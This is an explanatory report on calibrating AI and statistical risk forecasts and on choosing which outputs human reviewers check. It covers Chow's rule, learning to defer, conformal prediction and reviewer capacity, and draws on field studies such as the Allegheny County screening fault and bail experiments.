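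Errors were smaller in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where models' estimates of success rates on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, were off by 2.1 to 4.5 points on average. But each estimate covered about 1,500 tasks, and a rate for a large group is easier to estimate than the risk in a single case.

Newer versions have since replaced the models in these tests, and the results may not apply to them.

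### Post-training and recalibration

After a language model learns from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before this post-training and noticeably worse after it. That finding is now dated, and it concerned confidence in answers rather than the risk of future events. Nel suggests that the same kind of training may explain overconfidence in newer models, but did not compare any model before and after the training.

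The effect depends on what the training rewards. If a model earns a reward only for the right answer, it gains nothing by distinguishing a 60% chance from a 95% chance. Turtel and colleagues instead rewarded gpt-oss-120b with the log score:

score = y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% gets a log score of −2.3 and a forecast of 60% gets −0.9. The log score, like the Brier score, is strictly proper, which means the expected score is best only when the forecast equals the true probability. This training cut the ECE from 0.127 to 0.040 and the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145, level with GPT-5.

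Jang and colleagues trained a much smaller model. A final training stage that combined the log score with a reward for ranking patients correctly cut the model's average expected calibration error (ECE) over five datasets from 0.180 to 0.038. Both studies tested their models on patients from the same data sources as the training cases, so they do not show how the models would perform at a new hospital.

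The corrections used for ordinary risk models can also work for language models. The system in *AIA Forecaster* averages ten forecasts for each question, and the averages were too close to 50%. Platt scaling with a slope of 1.73, a value from earlier research, moves a forecast of 80% to 92%. It improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Isotonic regression fitted on a different set of questions improved the score only to 0.113.

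A correction fitted to one model may be harmful if developers apply it to another. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on the Kalshi questions were already too extreme, and a slope of 1.73 would have made them more so. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also found that language models' stated percentages were overconfident. A separate model, trained on both outcomes and human forecasts, corrected them better than Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Human forecasters still did much better, with a Brier score of 0.061.

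Recalibration cannot restore information that the forecasts have lost. If reasoning pushes nearly every patient's probability to almost 0 or 1, recalibration can shift the probabilities of the two groups but cannot reliably distinguish between patients within each group. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by having their model write out the evidence for each outcome and then give its answer without stating a conclusion in between.

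### Setting aside uncertain answers

A calibrated language model can help people decide which of its answers to check. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) reports an example from October 2026. The model was given an article about a randomised trial, along with a treatment, a comparison treatment and an outcome. It had to classify the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or not significantly different.

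Li extended a small open model with a component that assigns a probability to each of the three answers, and trained it on 5,279 examples. Temperature scaling, fitted on 654 other examples, then divided the log-odds by 1.34. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.037 to 0.017 on 1,218 test prompts from 333 articles.

The model got 89 of the 1,218 answers wrong, or 7.3%. Li then set aside the 243 answers (20%) with the lowest confidence. These contained 64 of the errors, an error rate of 26%, while the remaining 975 answers contained 25, or 2.6%. The most confident 35% of answers contained no errors. Li did not calculate confidence intervals for these figures.

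Setting answers aside improves the final result only if the answers that replace them are more accurate. Li passed the 243 answers set aside to a larger language model that had not been trained on the task, with no human review. Overall accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 92.7% for the small model alone.

The result has limits even for reading trials. The correct answers have been public since 2019, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them. Accuracy fell to 52% without the article and 57% with only its title, so the model depended on the text, but Li could not tell whether the titles revealed the results or helped the model recall the trials. When Li swapped the two treatments, the model reversed only 67% of its "increased" and "decreased" answers, although nearly all should have changed.

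Confidence can also stop being a good guide to accuracy on harder material. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model challenge another's answers to graduate-level science questions. The 77% of answers that were unchanged after the challenge were right 84% of the time. On a harder exam, with weaker pairs of models, the answers that the challenger accepted were sometimes no more accurate than those it rejected, or even less so.

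Li's result may not carry over to risk forecasts for a more basic reason. The article contained the answer to each of Li's questions, so low confidence meant that the model might have misread it. A patient's notes do not contain the outcome being forecast, so a forecast of 50% may be exactly right, and a doctor who reviews it may be no more certain.

Suppose the invented hospital predicts "will deteriorate" for the patients at 60% and "will stay well" for everyone else. It is wrong about 690 of the 10,000 patients, or 6.9%. It then sends human reviewers the 2,000 patients with forecasts nearest 50%: everyone at 60% or 30%, and a random half of those at 10%. The error rate among the other 8,000 falls to 3.9%, but all 310 remaining errors are patients who deteriorated after the system had classed them as safe and nobody had checked them. They make up almost half of the hospital's 650 deteriorations.

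## Which outputs are worth the cost of a human check?

When the hypothetical hospital sent reviewers the 2,000 patients with forecasts nearest 50%, 310 of the patients nobody checked deteriorated. Choosing patients this way treats a missed deterioration and a needless treatment as equally bad. To choose better, the hospital has to estimate, on a common scale, the harm from each kind of error and the effort of each review, then review the cases where a check is expected to prevent enough harm to outweigh the effort.

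### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose every error costs the same, and a machine can refuse to classify a case at a fixed, smaller cost. If q is the machine's probability for its most likely answer, giving that answer costs (1 − q) × the cost of an error on average. The machine should therefore refuse when

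1 − q > cost of a refusal ÷ cost of an error

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, a person should review every case in which the system is less than 90% sure, which for a risk forecast means any probability between 10% and 90%. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives a version of this rule that also covers errors with unequal costs: the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering is greater than the cost of abstaining.

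Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases refused at each threshold. The calculation doesn't require outcomes, because the forecast for a case exactly at the threshold has a known chance of being wrong. It works only if the probabilities are right. The forecasts implied 240 errors among the 8,000 patients the hospital did not review, but there were 310.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors. Setting a separate threshold for each class worked better than Chow's rule on remote-sensing images.

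### Unequal errors and a fallible reviewer

Suppose a missed deterioration costs the hospital 20, a needless treatment costs 5 and a review costs 1. For a patient whose risk is p, the hospital has these options:

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the patient alone | 20p |
| Treat without review | 5 × (1 − p) |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | 1 |
| Ask a reviewer who errs 10% of the time | 1 + 0.1 × (20p + 5 × (1 − p)) |

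Without reviewers, treating a patient costs less than leaving them alone when p is above 20%. Review by a perfect reviewer costs less than leaving the patient alone when p is above 5%, and less than treating when p is below 80%, so a perfect reviewer should see forecasts between 5% and 80%.

The fallible reviewer misses 10% of the patients who would deteriorate and orders treatment for 10% of those who would stay well. The cost of this review simplifies to 1.5 + 1.5p, which gives two break-even points:

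- 20p = 1.5 + 1.5p, so p = 8.1%
- 5 − 5p = 1.5 + 1.5p, so p = 53.8%

This reviewer should see forecasts between about 8% and 54%. The range shrinks mostly at the top. For a patient with a 60% risk, treating at once gives an average loss of 2.0, while a review gives 2.4, because the reviewer sometimes withholds a treatment the patient needs.

The hospital knows what happened to its 10,000 patients, so it can work out what each policy would have cost with the fallible reviewer:

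| Policy | Patients reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No review, treating forecasts above 20% | 0 | 12,000 |
| Review of everyone | 10,000 | 15,975 |
| Review of raw forecasts between 8% and 54% | 2,800 | 9,540 |
| Review of calibrated forecasts between 8% and 54% | 3,000 | 9,360 |

Reviewing every output is worse overall than reviewing none. Without review, staff miss 410 deteriorations and give 760 needless treatments. Reviewing every output reduces the missed deteriorations to 65, but it raises the needless treatments to 935, and the reviews cost 10,000.

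The last two rows differ because of the 200 patients with a raw forecast of 60%. That forecast is above 54%, so staff treat them all without review, at a cost of 600 for the 120 needless treatments. Only 40% of these patients deteriorate, which is well inside the range for review. Logistic recalibration lowers their forecast to about 39%, so a reviewer checks them and the cost falls to 420. Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it moves the wrong forecasts outside the range that people review.

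The 7,000 patients at the bottom cost 4,200 under either reviewing policy, almost half the total, because 210 of them deteriorate without being reviewed. Reviewing the whole group would cost more, at 7,000, even if the reviewer never made a mistake. The hospital can reduce this loss only with cheaper reviews or with forecasts that identify which patients in the group are at risk.

The worse the reviewer, the fewer cases are worth reviewing:

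| Reviewer's error rate | Forecasts worth reviewing | Lowest total cost, with calibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% to 80% | 7,200 |
| 10% | 8% to 54% | 9,360 |
| 20% | 12% to 38% | 10,880 |
| 30% | 16% to 26% | 11,520 |
| 37.5% or more | none | 12,000 |

A 10% error rate is optimistic for reviewers who must predict a future event. To correctly pick out 90% of the patients who will deteriorate, a doctor would need a lot of information that the system lacks. The figure is more plausible for fraud that has already happened, because an investigator can ask for documents. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally reliable on every case, but a patient who is hard for the model to assess may be hard for the doctor too. The next section covers measured error rates for real reviewers.

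### What each extra review saves

If reviewers cannot see all 3,000 patients, the hospital should start with those for whom a review saves most. The savings below again assume a 10% error rate:

| Next patients to review | Saving per review | Review rate so far | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 0% | 12,000 |
| Raw forecast of 30% (20% deteriorate) | 2.20 | 8% | 10,240 |
| Raw forecast of 60% (40% deteriorate) | 0.90 | 10% | 10,060 |
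| Raw forecast of 10% (10% deteriorate) | 0.35 | 30% | 9,360 |
| Raw forecast of 2% (3% deteriorate) | −0.95 | 100% | 15,975 |

Reviewing the first 8% of patients produces two-thirds of the possible saving. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that returns always diminish if an organisation reviews cases in order of expected saving.

Human review is most valuable for patients whose real risk is 20%, the point at which the hospital would otherwise be undecided about treating them. That point is 50% only when the two errors are equally harmful. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) derives the result for equally harmful errors, assuming perfect calibration and a perfect reviewer. If a patient's risk is p, a review prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever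 is smaller, and this probability is highest when p is 50%.

Researchers usually plot errors instead of costs. A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the cases that the software handles alone, for each share of cases it handles. For the hospital, if the software predicts the more likely outcome and reviewers take the forecasts nearest 50%, the curve runs as follows:

| Share handled without review | Error rate among those cases |
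|---|---|
| 100% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 3.0% |

The curve then stays flat at 3%, because all the remaining patients have the same forecast and the software has no basis for choosing among them. This kind of curve doesn't show how well the reviewers do with the other cases. It also gives a missed deterioration no more weight than a needless treatment, so a manager cannot use it to find the best review rate.

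A curve falls quickly when the forecasts are sharp, with many close to 0% or 100%. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that, with calibrated scores and a perfect but costly check, the best policy always has two thresholds and checks the cases between them. The average cost is then the mean of the lowest expected cost for each case, which for the hospital is the smallest of 20p, 5 × (1 − p) and 1. If a system gave every patient the base rate of 6.5%, the lowest-cost option would be to review all 10,000 patients, at a cost of 10,000. The hospital's forecasts, once calibrated, reduce the total to 7,200.

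### READY: a test on clinical audits

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trade-off to test whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use with a given amount of review. The team, mostly at Scale AI, ran 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent has to determine whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each audit, the agent searches the record, answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence. A person reviews every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. The answers are about past events, so they are not forecasts, but the choice of which ones to review is the same.

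The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

For each agent, the team used 375 cases to choose the threshold that required the least review while giving an estimated reliability of at least 81%, five points above the target of 76%. It then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. An agent qualified if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

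| Agent | Accuracy alone | Review rate | Reliability | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed about a quarter less review. Sonnet 5's stated confidence also better separated its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC of 0.68 against 0.60). The accuracies come from the first half of the cases and the other figures from the second.

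Review rates at a single target can also mislead. Qwen needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax, even though Qwen's confidence was a better guide. Qwen stated only certain confidence values, which limited the possible thresholds, and the nearest one put it far above the target. This does not explain Sonnet 5's lead over GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 needed less review and was also more reliable.

Of the 16 agents, 15 qualified. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only five different confidence values and could qualify only if people reviewed everything. Over the whole range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the five-point margin and 46% without it, because a threshold that only just reaches the target on one set of cases will often miss it on the next.

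No person reviewed these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, then calculated the minimum accuracy each agent would need from them to qualify. This was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The assumption also caps reliability at 90%. With a reliability target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its answers, so the savings in review at the 76% target depend on accepting that almost one answer in four may be wrong.

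### Learning to defer

READY gives the reviewer one success rate for every case. In learning to defer, developers train a rule to predict where the human will do better. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give its ideal form when all errors cost the same. The rule sends a case to the human if

P(human is right | record) > P(system is right | record)

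For patients with a real risk of 20%, a system that predicts they will stay well is right about 80% of the time. If a doctor is right about 90% of the surgical patients in this group and 70% of the medical ones, the rule sends the doctor only the surgical patients. With equal numbers of each, the doctor's average is also 80%, so a rule that used only the average would give no reason to involve the doctor.

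Some methods train the system together with the rule that chooses which outputs a person checks, while others add the rule to a finished model. Either way, developers who want to predict when a particular doctor will be right need past cases with both the true outcome and that doctor's judgment. A system under development usually has few such cases.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a more elaborate rule is worth the trouble. Their model predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. With those costs and a perfect reviewer, a person should check any day the model calls safe if the chance of error is above 1%, but a day it calls warm only if the chance is above 33%. They compared several policies on 1,208 later days:

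| Policy | Cost per day | Days reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, using the model's own confidence | 0.416 | 31% |
| Separate model of the chance of error | 0.567 | 44% |
| No review, with a threshold chosen for the costs | 0.596 | 0% |
| Two versions of learning to defer | 1.048 and 1.310 | |

The separate model ranked errors slightly better than the prediction model's confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869, but still cost more. It had only 1,195 days of data to learn from, which is very little for distinguishing a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. It beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other prediction models. Simply recalibrating each model's confidence also beat Chow's rule on six, so much of the separate model's benefit seems to come from correcting the probabilities. The learning-to-defer versions could not retrain the prediction model, so they may not show the method at its best.

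Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers with different levels of accuracy. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the rule selects. The model was right on 93% of the days the rule selected, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. Such a reviewer might still be worth having if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, since accuracy counts the two equally.

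The team also applied the model to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A safeguard that looks for unfamiliar inputs flagged every day at every station for review. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost of any policy at eight stations, but only with a perfect reviewer and no limit on the number of reviews. The safeguard detected that the model was unsuited to these stations, but its flags could not help in choosing which days to review.

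### When the reviewer knows something the system cannot see

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a deferral rule cannot always find the cases in which the human is better. Any such rule sorts cases into groups and treats all the cases in a group alike. If its estimates of the human's accuracy are calibrated for those groups, it makes the fewest possible errors if and only if the groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the system is. The more specialised the human's knowledge, the finer the groups have to be. In the extreme case, the rule would contain so much of the human's knowledge that it could make the prediction itself.

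The requirement cannot be met when the human relies on information that the rule does not have. Suppose the system is right about 80% of a group of patients whose records look the same. A nurse has noticed something at the bedside for half of them, and she is right about 95% of that half and 55% of the rest. Her average is 75%, so the best available rule never refers a patient to her, and accuracy stays at 80%. If the rule had a record of which patients she had noticed something about, accuracy would be 87.5%, a gain that further training on the existing records cannot provide.

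The loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the nurse or the system is better. If the nurse were right about 95% of one half and 85% of the other, she would beat the system on both, and the rule would correctly send everyone to her. The hospital can also let her ask for a review, since she knows when she has noticed something.

Another way round the limit is to have the human judge every case and combine that judgment with the forecast. Suppose a patient's forecast is 20% and a nurse, who errs 10% of the time in each direction, expects a deterioration. By Bayes' rule the risk becomes

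(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If she expects the patient to stay well, it becomes 2.7%. This uses her hidden knowledge without anyone having to predict when she has any. But she has to look at every patient, which deferral was meant to spare her.

The formula also assumes that, among patients with the same outcome, the nurse's mistakes are unrelated to the forecast. If the nurse and the forecast both rely on the same blood test, the formula counts that test twice and the result is too extreme. Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this in 28,997 image classifications by 145 people, where the best-calibrated image model never produced the best combined forecast. It did in a test on skin lesions, where a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

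### Conformal methods and error guarantees

All the rules so far depend on good probabilities. Conformal methods offer a guarantee that holds even if the model is poor. They produce a set of outcomes that the data do not rule out, in three steps:

1. For each past patient, subtract from 1 the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. A patient with a 30% forecast who stayed well scores 0.3, and one who deteriorated scores 0.7.
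2. Find the cutoff that at least 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new patient, keep each outcome whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the set contains one outcome, the software acts on it. If it contains both or neither, a person decides. On average, the set will contain the true outcome for at least 90% of new patients. This guarantee assumes that past and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift violates that assumption.

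A 90% guarantee can be nearly useless for rare events. With the hospital's 10,000 outcomes, the cutoff is 0.3. Patients with forecasts of 2%, 10% and 30% all get the single outcome "stays well", and those with 60% get an empty set. The sets contain the true outcome for 92.3% of patients, which meets the guarantee, but all of those patients stayed well. Of the 650 who deteriorated, the software would leave 570 unreviewed.

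The usual remedy is a class-conditional method, which sets one cutoff for patients who deteriorated and another for those who stayed well, so that the guarantee holds within each group. At the hospital, this method leaves both outcomes possible for every patient with a forecast of 2% or 10%, so reviewers have to see 9,000 patients. The guarantee doesn't account for the cost of reviews, and even with perfect reviewers the total cost would be 12,800, which is more than with no review.

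*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared ordinary and class-conditional conformal prediction on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and faults in lorry brakes. With a target of 90%, the ordinary method's prediction sets contained the true outcome for only 30.5% of the rare cases. The class-conditional method raised this to 92.2%, but left 38% of all cases for a person to decide.

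The evidence on cost is weaker. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 10, a false alarm at 1 and a review at 0.5. They report an average cost per case of 0.313 for conformal deferral and 0.510 for a threshold chosen to suit the costs, a saving of 39%. However, their main table gives a cost of 0.340 for the same kind of threshold, which would reduce the saving to 8%. The threshold policy uses no reviews, so a change in the cost of a review should not explain the difference. The table also seems to leave out the cost of reviews. Including it raises the average to about 0.33 for the class-conditional method and about 0.38 for a more cautious version that refers 72% of cases for review.

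The savings also varied between datasets, from 14% for loan defaults to 65% for lorry faults, where technicians would review 34% of cases. Singh and colleagues calculate that deferral still produces savings if reviewers err less than 18% of the time. They warn that the cutoff for the rare class is unstable when it is based on fewer than about 50 past events.

The error level in a conformal guarantee can differ widely from the review rate, though the two are easy to confuse. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which tests passport-style photographs against international rules, reports that an error level of 10% sent 10.4% of decisions back for a new photograph. But at the same error level, the invented hospital would review 2% of patients with the ordinary method and 90% with the class-conditional one.

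Kiyani and colleagues offer a guarantee that does not require exchangeable cases. Their software adjusts its two thresholds after each check to keep the long-run rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections near chosen limits. This works only because the software also sends a small random share of the confident cases for checking. Without those checks, a system that had become wrongly confident would accept everything and get no evidence of its mistakes. The hospital's random audit of unflagged patients serves the same purpose.

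In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, a language model solved 44.2% when every step was checked, using 5.32 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. With the selective method, it solved 43.1% using 2.87, or 46% fewer. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, with 60% solved using 2 checks each, compared with 63.5% using 2.8. The tests treated these checks as always right and involved no human reviewers. The method's error guarantee is an average over all cases, so one ward could have far more errors than another.

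### Limits on reviewers' capacity

If we set a fixed penalty of 1 per review, we assume that a reviewer is available. Suppose the hospital issues 100 forecasts a day and sends 30 of them for review. Two reviewers who can each handle 12 a day complete 24, so the backlog grows by six every day. Singh and colleagues state that, to avoid this, the hospital must send fewer cases for review than all the reviewers together can complete. Even then, a queue can form on a busy afternoon.

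Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the price. A case should go to a person only if

expected cost of an error > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting it causes

Suppose the hospital's reviewers finish one case an hour and each hour of waiting costs 0.05 per patient. If ten patients are already waiting and no more arrive, adding another raises the total cost of waiting by 0.05 × 11 = 0.55. That is more than the 0.35 saved by reviewing a patient with a 10% forecast, so staff should not add such patients until the queue is shorter. With 20 waiting, the added cost is 1.05, and only patients with a raw forecast of 30% are still worth adding. The best thresholds therefore change during the day with the length of the queue.

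Saketos and colleagues also deal with a system whose accuracy is not yet known. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it, and only after the answer has waited in the queue. If a few early results make answers at one confidence level look more accurate than they are, the system may stop sending those answers for review, which would leave the error uncorrected. Their method avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy, which rises as evidence accumulates. Reviews are therefore frequent at first and become rarer at the confidence levels where the system proves reliable.

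In a simulation with 50,000 medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could answer each question before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. The method assumes that experts are always right and that the mix of questions does not change. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most other methods with workload limits need past data to learn from before use, and a new system has none.

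Long queues may also make reviewers less accurate. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Most learning-to-defer methods would have treated the last case like the first. Zhang and colleagues instead let the reviewer's accuracy depend on the number of cases already handled. In one of their settings, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the reviewer warms up, and then falls towards 70%. Their software learns to reserve the reviewer for hard cases and, late in a session, to leave some of those to the model too. It also keeps the share of cases sent to the reviewer within set limits.

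On four sets of images, a method that accounts for reviewer fatigue was more accurate than methods that assume the reviewer's accuracy is constant, with the same share of cases reviewed. But the fatigue was simulated. The software generated the reviewer's mistakes from the same kind of curve the method was learning to use, and treated the reviewer as fully rested at the start of each session.

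## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

The hospital's cost calculations simply assumed that a reviewer errs 10% of the time. Studies of real reviewers give much less tidy results.

Reviewers help only if they override wrong outputs far more often than right ones. Suppose a system is wrong in 70 of every 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors removes 35. If she also overrides 4% of the 930 correct outputs, she adds 37, so the final decisions contain 72 errors instead of 70. The more accurate the system, the fewer correct outputs a reviewer can override before she does more harm than good. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong as well as how many were overridden.

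### The fault in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool let researchers compare human decisions with known errors. After the county introduced the tool, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so hotline call workers saw wrong scores for some families. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared recalculated scores with workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 referrals.

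At the time, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory" flag on a referral, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged referrals, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Referrals that should have had a flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

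The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated cases in the same 11-to-15 range, the county later provided services in more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

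The comparison is also imperfect because the fault did not affect referrals at random. In a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the worker. The odds that workers investigated an underestimated referral were still about 1.7 times the odds for a comparable, correctly scored one. If workers had only recognized and corrected for the wrong scores, the odds would have been about equal. The families in the underestimated referrals probably differed in other ways that worried the workers, so the original comparison may overstate how well workers spotted errors.

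The follow-up also found a slight automation bias where the tool required a supervisor's approval. It estimated that a mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and that the resulting investigations had about a quarter of the usual odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Neither estimate was significant at the strict 1% level that Fogliato and colleagues had set, but together they suggest that some families were investigated because of the fault.

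Errors in flags and extreme scores may be the most worrying. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, a mistaken score does little harm when it is mid-range, such as 10, but can lead to an investigation when it is 20.

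### Experiments with lay reviewers

Reviewers without extra information have done worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school pupils ranked in a maths test. Each participant received recommendations from either a statistical model or an equally accurate person. Sele and Chugunova randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the recommendations unchanged. The other 184 could change them, and did so 63% of the time.

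Participants' changes to the system's recommendations made the predictions slightly worse. Final predictions were off by 18.0 percentile points on average when people could intervene and 17.4 when they could not. Participants changed 64% of the more accurate recommendations but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 points. When they intervened, they moved the least accurate recommendations by 9.6 points on average, compared with 11.3 for the more accurate ones.

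These differences are small, but for review to work they would have to be in the opposite direction. The likely reason is that participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model used. A very large error usually means that a pupil did much better or worse than such facts suggest, and participants could not tell that from what was on the screen.

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested risk forecasts directly. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate whether defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested, and 732 to estimate whether borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases with known outcomes. The table gives the results as Brier scores, for which lower is better:

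| Forecaster | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| People who saw the model's forecast | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| People who made their own forecast first, then saw the model's | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| Model alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

The model's forecasts helped people, but on average people would have done better by copying them. Green and Chen presented the forecasts in five ways, and participants could not judge the model's accuracy or their own with any of them. With three of the five, people judging defendants relied less on the model when its forecasts were better. Explaining which facts had raised or lowered a forecast did not make people more accurate.

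Telling participants the outcome after each case made them less accurate than only showing them the forecasts. The outcome was always yes or no, so many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, treating one outcome as proof that a probability had been wrong.

The participants also responded to the forecasts differently depending on the defendant's race. When a forecast was higher than the one they would have made unaided, they moved about half of the way towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. The experiments show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does in court, because none of the participants was a judge or a loan officer.

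### Judges and admissions officers

Only one field trial has randomly varied whether judges see a risk assessment, according to a review of research on AI and judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to require cash bail (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). In randomly selected cases, the judge also received risk scores and a recommendation (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

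The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges with the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many errors of each kind as judges without it. The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges because they called for cash bail too often. Human review was therefore worth having in Dane County, though the county would have lost little by not using the tool at all.

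Judges differ a great deal in how well they override an algorithm, and a court's average would hide that difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2023 working paper by Victoria Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges who set bail with an algorithm's advice. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, most of them no better than chance, while the other 10% did better than the algorithm.

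People do not necessarily rely on a system more as they get used to it. Judges in Virginia used a sentencing tool less over the years.

Admissions officers at a selective American university also seem to have been hard to sway. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Among applicants whose scores differed, the admission rate was about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference of 0.42 percentage points that chance could explain.

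Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. This result is less firm than the large sample suggests. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points, and because so few places were available, an effect at the upper end would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. In 72% of the disagreements, the scores were only one or two steps apart. Officers who ignored the scores would also have produced the same result, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would catch a bad score.

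Discretion can also change whom the errors affect. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the Allegheny hotline in which the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children was 20% under the algorithm alone and 9% after workers used their judgment. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges imposed harsher bail conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

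### People and AI combined

The largest meta-analysis of such experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

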